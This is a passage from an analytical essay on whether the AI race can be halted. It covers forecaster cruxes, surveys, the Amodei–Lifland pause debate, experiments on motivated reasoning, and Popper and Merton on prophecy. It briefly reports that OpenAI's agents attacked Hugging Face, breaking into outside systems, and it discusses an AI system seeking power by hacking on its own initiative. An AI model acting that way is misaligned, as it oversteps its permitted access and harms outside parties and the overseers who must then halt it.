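The disagreement shrinks by one point, or about 5% on the study's logarithmic scale. Even this small convergence depends on nothing alarming happening by 2030 and Yael becoming a little less worried as a result.

The answers to some questions would probably drive the groups further apart. One such question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own risk estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which for the sceptics meant other superforecasters.

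Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if American economic growth sped up, or if a law required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

### What has happened to the cruxes since

Most of the questions stay open until the end of 2030, but some can resolve to yes earlier. One is whether an AI system will supply the key pieces of a solution to one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The answer is yes if the proof announced in November 2026 holds up and Claude did enough of the work. The sceptics had put the probability of a yes at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%.

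Yet neither group expected the answer to change its risk estimate much. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20% instead of about 24%. An AI success would therefore have left the concerned group slightly less worried.

Another question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. Observers could disagree about whether it has since happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the following months. A lenient judge might count the interruptions as disabling the system, while a strict one would say that OpenAI only paused training and then resumed it.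 The study had already described this difficulty. Someone who fears AI imagines a machine resisting a government, while a sceptic imagines a minor incident that technically counts.

The best crux is still open. The July attack showed agents breaking into outside systems, but an evaluator would have to find all three abilities for the answer to be yes. The question about alignment researchers will probably be answered no. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, remain very worried, so the other three would all have to halve their estimates for the answer to be yes.

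No later survey of the same 22 people seems to have appeared, so we don't know whether any of this has changed their views. Their track records may not settle the argument either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines an earlier, larger tournament from 2022, in which 38 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

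This seems to favor the more worried group, but only on AI questions. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy in forecasting the next three years had no clear relationship with their beliefs about risk by 2100.

### What surveys ask and what they leave out

Larger surveys include more people but fewer follow-up questions. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so can't be more likely, which means such figures depend partly on the wording.

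The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress over the next five years. About 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current pace.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a group of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are decades later than many people in the industry expect, partly because the panel's strict definition of AGI requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile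 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing these risks to developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators, which makes sense only if those groups can still do something about them.

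The public is more united than the researchers. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute is not neutral and chose the questions, but Gallup has no such stake and found a larger majority for its milder proposition.

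These surveys all ask how dangerous AI is, when it will arrive or what people want done about it, but few ask whether anyone can still stop its development. The expert panel has come closer than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a later round asked when a major government will restrict the release of a model. But restricting the release of a finished model is much easier than restricting the training of new ones.

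Participants in the 2023 debate forecast whether, by 2030, countries would have enforced an international agreement to stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant gave this a 5% chance and the median sceptic 3%. They gave higher odds, 25% and 15%, to a more modest step: an international body that included the United States and China and checked whether members kept to AI standards. These forecasts may be out of date, since they were made in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, long before OpenAI and Anthropic had paused anything. They also concern whether a pause will happen, not whether governments could arrange one.

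The participants also estimated the risk in each case.

| Group | Median risk of catastrophe if the pause happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 9% | 21.75% |
| Sceptics | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Neither row fits the claim that doom is locked in. The concerned group put the risk less than half as high in a world with a pause, but the pause would not cause all of that difference, because most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about what else would be true in that world.

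### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei rejected a pause in an essay on 30 November, and Eli Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, which wants one. The two sides agree on most of the facts but still disagree about whether to pause.

Lifland supports Amodei's calls for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases. Both want a waiting period before companies use a new model to improve later ones. They also think that the United States leads China by much less than several years, and that China must not win a race to superintelligence.

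Informed observers differ first about how much delay is enough. The AI Futures Project modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement to an AI model, starting in January 2027. This delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. A six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the modelling slightly understates the effect.

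These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who favour a pause. But if they are roughly right, the waiting period would gain less than half a year. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that much time would require a longer wait or other measures. His proposal allows a government agency to lengthen the period substantially.

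Under Lifland's plan, the United States would first pause AI research to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One model for the agreement, which he calls Plan S, appears to be the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. He would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means.

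Plan B is close to what Amodei already recommends, so the two men disagree more about whether to pause and ask China first than about what to do if China refuses. That disagreement depends on four questions.

| Crux | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| How long safety research needs | An extra year or two could help greatly | Many years |
| Whether a domestic slowdown is enough | Apparently yes, as Lifland reads him | No, because the American lead is too short |
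| Whether China would agree to stop | Seeks cooperation on safety, but calls a pause infeasible | Uncertain, but worth a serious attempt |
| What delay costs | Medical and other benefits, and the risk that authoritarian states get there first | Less than building dangerous AI too early, unless China wins |

Amodei also worries about delay because of his "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this view, a company that paused alone and fell behind would lose some of its influence over other companies' safety practices. The argument has little force against a pause that binds them all.

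### How one different number reverses the verdict

Imagine two more observers, Dora and Emil, who agree about almost everything. Both think superintelligence built with today's knowledge would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that enough safety research would steadily lower the risk to 2%. Both think the United States is nine months ahead and can use all of that lead for a slowdown at home. If the United States paused first, they see a 20% chance that China would agree to a deal lasting as long as the research required. If China refused, the United States would return to the domestic slowdown, but the failed attempt would have let China catch up, adding five percentage points to the risk.

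They differ only about how long the research would take. Dora says one year and Emil says ten.

For Dora, nine months is three quarters of the time required, so a slowdown at home cuts the risk to 30 − 0.75 × 28 = 9%. Pausing first gives a risk of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (9 + 5) = 11.6%. Emil's figures in the table are calculated the same way.

| | Risk with a slowdown at home | Risk if the US pauses first and seeks a deal |
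|---|---|---|
| Dora (1 year) | 9% | 11.6% |
| Emil (10 years) | 27.9% | 26.7% |

Dora sides with Amodei and Emil with Lifland. The numbers are invented, but they show which kinds of evidence would change either verdict.

The American lead is the easiest to measure. If it were three months instead of nine, a slowdown at home would leave Dora with a 23% risk, and pausing first would leave her with 22.8%. In this example, a shrinking lead is a reason to seek a deal, because a slowdown at home can no longer achieve much, though people often cite it as a reason not to pause.

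Evidence about China could change Dora's or Emil's mind. Dora would support a pause if she thought the chance of a deal was above 42%, and Emil would stop supporting one if he thought it was below 16%. They would learn far more from a serious American offer on equal terms than from speeches. Lifland's pause is partly meant as such a signal, but it would be a large sacrifice if China refused. Governments could risk less by first offering a pause that begins only when both sides join.

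Evidence about how long safety research needs is harder to get, because nobody knows what the finished work would look like. In the 2023 debate, both groups saw only a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. That favours Emil only slightly, because Amodei is counting on careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold models back, which might work without a complete theory. Amodei's view would gain support if researchers repeatedly succeeded in making more capable models safe, and Lifland's would if there were repeated surprises like those of the summer of 2026.

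The cost of delay is only partly a question of evidence. Emil prefers a pause because of a 1.2-percentage-point difference in risk, and his deal would delay superintelligence by ten years instead of nine months. With a 20% chance of getting the deal, he expects 1.85 extra years of delay. He should therefore change sides if he thinks a year of delay is as bad as a 0.64-point increase in the risk, which is about 50 million deaths in a world of eight billion. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If Emil believed that superintelligence would quickly prevent most of those deaths, and counted only people alive today, he would join Dora. Medical research could show whether that hope is realistic, but not how much weight he should give to the people who would never be born if the gamble failed.

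## Experiments on motivated reasoning, temperament and belief in inevitability

Dora and Emil calculate their verdicts, but real people may choose a verdict first and then look for calculations that support it. Each side in the dispute suspects the other of doing this. On one account, developers call AGI inevitable to avoid feeling responsible for it. On another, campaigners believe in a pause because they couldn't bear to give up. Psychologists call this tendency motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. They have tested several versions of it, though mostly on elections, traffic laws and smoking bans.

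### Coming to like what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. The questionnaire began with a forecast, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

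Committed voters liked a candidate more when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party. Republicans who read that Gore would win thought better of a Gore presidency, and worse of a Bush one, than Republicans who read that Gore would lose. Democrats showed the same pattern, although the improvement in their view of Bush fell short of statistical significance. People with no party showed no clear change.

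The forecast also told people how their fellow citizens would vote, so they may just have been following the crowd. In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. When the change was very large, students rated it as more desirable the more likely it was, whether fees were going up or down. Their ratings of small changes did not rise with likelihood.

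These experiments changed what people wanted by changing what they expected. Repeating that superintelligence is inevitable might therefore make people like the idea more. But the experiments don't explain why anyone believes it is inevitable. Their findings also fit the pessimists badly, since Yudkowsky and Soares have not come to like superintelligence despite years of expecting somebody to build it.

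Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether the desire for an outcome or the expectation of it came first. Kay and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people's ratings of an event's likelihood and desirability correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. An executive who both wants and expects superintelligence may have come to want it because he expects it, or the other way around.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

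A small chance that a restriction won't happen may reverse how people react to it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Another read that it would do so if most officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only about safety, the first group viewed lower limits more favourably and the second less favourably, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects occurred almost entirely among frequent drivers.

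The researchers then asked 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought a ban in the United States was certain cared less about using their phones at the wheel than people who had read nothing about a ban. People who thought the ban had even a small chance of failing cared more. News of a ban in India made no such difference, which suggests people weren't simply concluding that a certain ban must be sensible.

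Laurin explains the result in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. She says that if she can't change a restriction, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", but if she has a chance of beating it, she has reason to want the forbidden thing more and fight for it.

If people react to AI in the same way, telling them "AGI is certain" could lead them to accept it, while telling them "AGI is 95% likely" could lead them to oppose it, even though the two forecasts are close. This is an inference from experiments on speed limits and phones, and Laurin and her co-authors warn that people might refuse to rationalize some restrictions even when those restrictions are certain, such as a government decree that the state will arrange all marriages. Extinction would presumably be another example.

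The two sets of experiments also don't fully agree. The later result implies that the Stanford students should have resisted the large fee increase, because an 80% chance is not a certainty. They may have, but Kay and colleagues couldn't tell because they had no comparison group that received no forecast. They could show that students disliked the increase less at 80% than at 20%, but not whether the forecast had made them like it more than before. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, later found that people also accepted a restrictive policy more readily when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare.

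### When a policy takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, went on to study real policies. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the three studies:

- In San Francisco, people who answered a survey just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more positive about it than people who answered just before.
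- Smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios. After a law banned smoking there, they gave lower figures for the same earlier period, as if the law had cost them less. Smokers whose second survey came just before the law took effect did not revise their figures.
- Americans took two surveys before Donald Trump's first inauguration and another within three days after it. They viewed his presidency more favourably once it had begun. So, on the whole, did those who had wanted somebody else or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

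Laurin concludes that opinion polls exaggerate the opposition a new policy will meet once it is in force. This finding helps both sides of the AI debate, because people might get used to superintelligence soon after it arrived, but might get used to a ban on it just as quickly. A politician who rejects a pause because voters would never accept it may be overestimating their resistance.

The size of the effect varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but that opinion moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

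The theory behind the early experiments also warrants caution. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their beliefs to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that many laboratories jointly repeated a well-known dissonance experiment from 1983. The replication failed, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses what to conclude from that. The 1983 experiment tested how people justify their own actions, not how they adjust to events they didn't choose, so the failed replication doesn't refute Kay's or Laurin's results. But 76 students in three groups, about 25 in each, are too few to support a theory of how nations will respond to AI.

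### Experiments on AI itself

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked roughly 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt AI for hiring or lending. A third of them first read an essay arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, which the researchers called "AI fatalism". This group recommended AI 0.28 standard deviations less strongly than those who read no essay. Another third read that a biased algorithm might still be fairer than a biased human, and they became more favourable towards adopting AI.

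Telling managers that a flaw was inevitable made them turn the technology down. But they were free to refuse it, and a citizen who hears that AGI itself is inevitable may not feel that she is.

Other researchers have varied what people are told about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found more support for AI among people who had read about it as social progress than among those who had read about it as a Pandora's box. A Pandora's box implies both danger and irreversibility, so the study can't separate their effects. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government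 safety nets.

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) advises people who write about AI to move away from stories of "inevitable harms". The advice may be sound, but the survey experiments behind it tested messages about bias in AI. FrameWorks ran them with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, when most of the public had barely heard of ChatGPT.

None of these researchers told one group that AGI was certain and another that governments could still stop it, then compared what the two groups were willing to do. Such tests are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. One would be cheap to run. It would need a third group that heard neither message and should measure actions, such as writing to a representative, as well as opinions.

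### Temperament, and insiders against outsiders

Some people suspect that optimism and pessimism about AI are mostly a matter of personality. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023. People who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to worry and low moods) were more pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or used to new technology were more optimistic. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

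These correlations come from one online sample and a ten-item personality questionnaire. They don't show that loneliness causes fear of AI, or who is right, since anxious people might exaggerate a danger or calm people might overlook it. Information can also change views of AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 workers. Facts about the technology shifted their opinions on its use in government, but being managed by an algorithm had little effect.

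Among experts, knowledge of AI safety may influence worry about AI more than temperament does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least worried tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The survey can't establish that ignorance explains their lack of worry, as pessimists are likely to conclude, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

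Insiders see AI differently from outsiders. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. About three quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers' and the public's views on AI that might have experiences of its own. Average support for regulating such systems now was 0.81 among the public and −0.09 among the researchers, on a scale with a midpoint of 0.

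Neither survey identifies the staff of frontier laboratories as a separate group or includes a question on whether anyone can stop the race. Even if one did, a difference between the answers of staff and outsiders wouldn't prove that salaries had changed anyone's mind, because people who think the work is indefensible rarely apply for it. A better test would be to ask the same people the same questions before they joined a laboratory, while they worked there and after they left.

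### Who gains from believing what

Every position in the dispute has a suspected motive attached to it.

| Group | Belief that would suit them | Suspected reward | A complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Somebody will build AGI anyway | Less responsibility for the result | Amodei and Wang now say that companies can choose a different course |
| Investors | AGI is coming and nobody will stop it | Higher share prices | They lose money if they are wrong |
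| Campaigners | The danger is great, but there is still time | Hope, donations and a purpose | Extinction is a poor recruiting theme |
| Pessimists | Catastrophe is very likely | A reputation for having seen it first | MIRI lost hope in its own research programme |
| Critics of the technology | Superintelligence is hype | An audience, and expertise that keeps its value | Companies really do profit from exaggeration |

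The most familiar accusation of motivated reasoning is the one against developers. emilykbest, in *The Inevitablists*, wants people to use "inevitablist" for "someone advancing a belief that happens to enrich them". The belief can also ease a developer's conscience, because an engineer who thinks a rival would do the same work next month can tell himself that his own part makes no difference. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes how such a belief might form. A person acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, and often adopts them. The engineer may have taken the job for the pay and the interesting problems, and only later concluded that AGI was inevitable. This is plausible, but an engineer's salary isn't enough to show that it happened in his case.

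Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that stories about existential risk do not distract people from the harms AI already causes. Their study, which Huber presents for the University of Zurich, tested one of the charges against pessimists, that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, which would suit the companies responsible for them.

Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports message tests with 1,063 respondents. Existential risk did worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children did best. This is evidence against another charge, that campaigners talk about extinction because it wins support. A campaigner who cared only about attracting the public would choose a different subject. Wealthy donors may have other preferences, so the tests don't rule out a financial motive.

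### Hirschman's futility thesis

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that recurred over two centuries of opposition to reform: that a reform will make things worse (perversity), endanger something valuable (jeopardy), or change nothing (futility). Alexis de Tocqueville made a futility argument when he wrote that the French Revolution had changed less than people supposed, because the monarchy had already begun many of its reforms. Later, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would rule however many people could vote.

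Vinge used a futility argument against a ban: "If we stop, somebody else will build it." If he was right, a ban can't prevent superhuman AI everywhere, but it could still change who gets there first. People often shift from the futility claim that "a pause would achieve nothing" to the jeopardy claim that "a pause would hand the world to China". Each might be true of some pause, but they need different evidence and can't both be true of the same pause.

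Critics of the industry use the argument too. An essay in Transforming Society aims to overcome the "inevitability narrative", yet it predicts that the European Union's AI Act will fail to restrain AI and asks whether opponents should turn to direct action. Miotti's claim that slowing down would do "nothing" about extinction has the same form.

Hirschman's main complaint was that people declare a reform futile before anyone has had time to learn from its failures and correct them. His book doesn't show that futility arguments are always wrong. For example, officials who tried to stop the spread of strong encryption were wasting their time. The long and rather disreputable history of futility arguments is a reason to check them. For AI, that means looking at who could get the chips, how far behind they are, and what inspectors could see.

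### What a motive can and can't show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Zuckerberg's prediction of superintelligence is less informative because he has an interest in making it, but it could still be correct.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that an enforced pause is possible or impossible. An independent engineer would say "impossible" 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. On hearing her say so, you should raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to 80%. A chief executive with a fortune at stake would say "impossible" 95% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it weren't. His verdict should raise the probability only to

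0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

You have learned almost nothing from him, but you have no reason to go below 50% either. That would require thinking that he is more likely to call a pause impossible when it is possible than when it isn't. If he gives you an argument, you can check it.

Accusations of motive are also too easy to make. When Amodei said in January 2026 that nobody could substantially slow AI down, a critic could reply that his company profited from speed. The same critic could explain his September call for slower progress by saying that rules would burden his smaller rivals. If commercial self-interest fits both statements, it can't explain why he moved from one to the other. The attack on Hugging Face, which he cited himself, is a possible explanation because it happened between the two.

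People often give special weight to statements that require a sacrifice from the speaker, which are hard to dismiss as marketing. NDTV reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares without signing such an agreement.

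But people make sacrifices for false beliefs as well as true ones. A statement against self-interest shows that the speaker is sincere, but he may still have judged the question badly. In the example, if the chief executive says against his own interest that a pause is possible, the probability that a pause is impossible falls from 50% to 33%. The same statement from the engineer would lower it to 20%, because her opinion follows the facts more closely.

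News coverage of resignations is also selective, because reporters write about researchers who leave in alarm and seldom about colleagues who saw the same internal evidence and stayed. Some of those colleagues have more money at stake, and others disagree with those who left. People who leave may gain a public platform or the respect of friends, so even a statement that costs them money can be self-interested. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to publish his reasons, which others could then check without deciding how far to trust him.

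## Whether any observation could settle the dispute

People can check one another's reasons only if they agree on what would count against those reasons. Someone who calls AGI inevitable without naming a date can always say it will come later, so no delay could count against the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He also argued at length against people who claimed to know where history was heading.

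### Popper on eclipses and revolutions

Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Most scientific predictions are conditional. For example, water will boil if you heat it enough. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because they know that the necessary conditions hold and that nothing is about to disturb the Moon's orbit.

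Popper held that long-term prophecies work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close, because empty space separates it from other stars and its motions repeat. Human society keeps changing, so he saw no reason to think that revolutions can be predicted the way eclipses can.

Karl Popper criticised historicism, the belief that history follows its own laws towards a fixed end. Politicians who believe this think they can do little except ease the "birth pangs" of whatever is coming. Alexandr Wang criticised the same way of thinking in the AI industry.

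"AGI is inevitable" is an unconditional prophecy, and people usually support it with trends, such as the roughly 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity. Popper warned against mistaking trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend can end when its causes change, and the growth in computing capacity depends on investors and chip factories.

Karl Popper argued that history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance. If AGI needs new discoveries, nobody can be certain it will arrive. The same argument applies equally to certainty that AGI won't arrive, or that inspectors in 2040 will still be able to find dangerous training runs.

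Popper's argument is against the certainty implied by the word "inevitable", and it is compatible with forecasting. He accepted that trends can be useful in practice, and anyone can sensibly put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% or 90%.

### Writing the claim so that it can fail

To be testable, the claim that AGI is inevitable needs a date and, as with the falling ball, a list of the actions that supposedly can't prevent it. Here are two attempts:

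1. "Somebody will build AGI by the end of 2035."
2. "Somebody will build AGI by the end of 2035 even if, from 2028, the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect each other's data centres."

Version 1 could be proved false, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as AGI. But if it comes true, that won't show AGI was inevitable, because people might have been able to prevent it and never tried.

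Version 2 is a conditional prediction. If the two countries carry out the ban and nobody has built AGI by 2036, version 2 is false. If somebody builds AGI despite the ban, people who call AGI inevitable will have evidence for their view. If the countries never try a ban, version 2 remains untested, however many models the companies release.

Whether the two governments would ever agree to such a ban is a separate forecast, which can also fail.

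People can often rescue a failed prediction by adding an assumption, which is legitimate if others can check it. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated its position. Observers then found Neptune, in what Popper considered a model test. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers looked for it but never found it. Similarly, if a halt to AI development seems to be working, people who predicted it would fail can say that somebody is training in secret. Inspectors can check that claim, but not the claim that somebody will eventually build what the halt is meant to prevent.

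Campaigners who say that people can still stop the race also need to make their claim testable. No observation could refute it if they blame every failure to stop the race on a lack of political will. Miotti says the window is closing, but he should also say what would convince him that it had closed. The MIRI researcher Barnett comes closer to doing this by listing fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to act.

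The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a halt. Under a loose definition, OpenAI halted for 11 days in September 2026. A stricter definition would require every developer near the frontier in both countries to stop training more capable models for a year, and outside inspectors to confirm that they had.

### Why a halt would prove more than a race

A halt on that strict definition would refute the claim that the race is unstoppable. Another year of racing wouldn't prove the claim, because governments might have ways to stop the race that they haven't tried.

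Bayes' rule shows how far each observation should change someone's mind. Start with the probability of each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here "locked in" means that no joint action by the two governments could stop the race for a year. Suppose you think it equally likely that the race is locked in or not. You give a verified year-long halt a probability of 0.15 if the race is not locked in, and 0.01 if it is, because inspectors might be fooled. After seeing such a halt, your probability that the race is locked in should be

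(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 6%.

After a year without a halt, it should be

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 54%.

The table adds two more observations, each starting again from 50%.

| Observation | Probability if locked in | Probability if not | New probability of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified joint halt for a year | 0.01 | 0.15 | 6% |
| A year without one | 0.99 | 0.85 | 54% |
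| A short pause by one firm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| A serious attempt at a joint halt that fails | 0.99 | 0.5 | 66% |

A year without a halt changes the probability of lock-in little because you already thought such a year 92% likely. If every year were an independent trial with the same probabilities, five years without a halt would raise the probability of lock-in to 68%. It would take 15 years to pass 90%, and somebody might have built superintelligence by then. If governments are barely trying, so that the chance of a halt is only 2% a year even when one is possible, a year without one raises the probability from 50% to 50.3%.

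A failed attempt to stop the race would be much more informative than another year of not trying. Governments that want to know whether they can stop it therefore have a reason to try, even if they expect to fail.

The figure for a short pause can't be applied separately to each pause of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to some of the same dangers. Three independent pauses would cut the probability of lock-in to about 18%, but these were not independent. A sceptic who thinks they were too short to mean much could also reasonably put the chance of such a pause at 0.5 under both hypotheses, in which case observing one would not change the sceptic's estimate.

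All these inputs are illustrative. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. Nobody has such records for AI races that governments tried to stop, so the 0.15 and the 0.01 are guesses. The asymmetry holds for many other values, as long as a halt is unlikely either way but much more likely if the race isn't locked in.

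How much a verified halt should change someone's mind also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure that the race is locked in should drop to 37.5%, while someone who was 99% sure should drop only to 87%. Someone who is completely certain won't change their mind at all, so no observation could settle the dispute for them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect what it predicts. Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining such a prophecy as one that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

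*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a sociology handbook, notes that Popper called such feedback the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, Oedipus's father hears that his son will kill him and has the baby abandoned, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel on the road.

Another of Merton's examples resembles the AI race. Two nations believe that war is inevitable, so each treats the other's defensive moves as threats and builds up its own weapons, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. The same can happen in the assurance game. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, each country in the earlier example should stop if it is more than 40% confident that its rival will stop too. If both are 45% confident, they stop. But if a year of articles calling the race unstoppable has lowered their confidence to 35%, they both race, and the writers appear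 to have been right.

Merton called the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to what happened as proof. Amodei criticised the belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling, but his own claim in January 2026 that nobody could stop AI might have been self-fulfilling too, especially as he runs one of the companies that would have to stop.

Only some parts of the forecast can be self-fulfilling. Whether a given design would produce a superintelligence depends on the design, not on what people expect. But governments' decisions to sign a treaty depend heavily on what they expect of one another, like the decisions of the depositors in Merton's bank example. Nobody has measured how much talk of inevitability affects those expectations, and Merton's examples of the bank and the two nations only illustrate how it could.

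He offered one historical test. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, almost none of them broke strikes, which suggests that exclusion had caused much of the strikebreaking used to justify it. The United States and China could run a similar test by agreeing to a short, inspected pause in AI development. If they then raced less, mutual suspicion had probably been one cause of the race.

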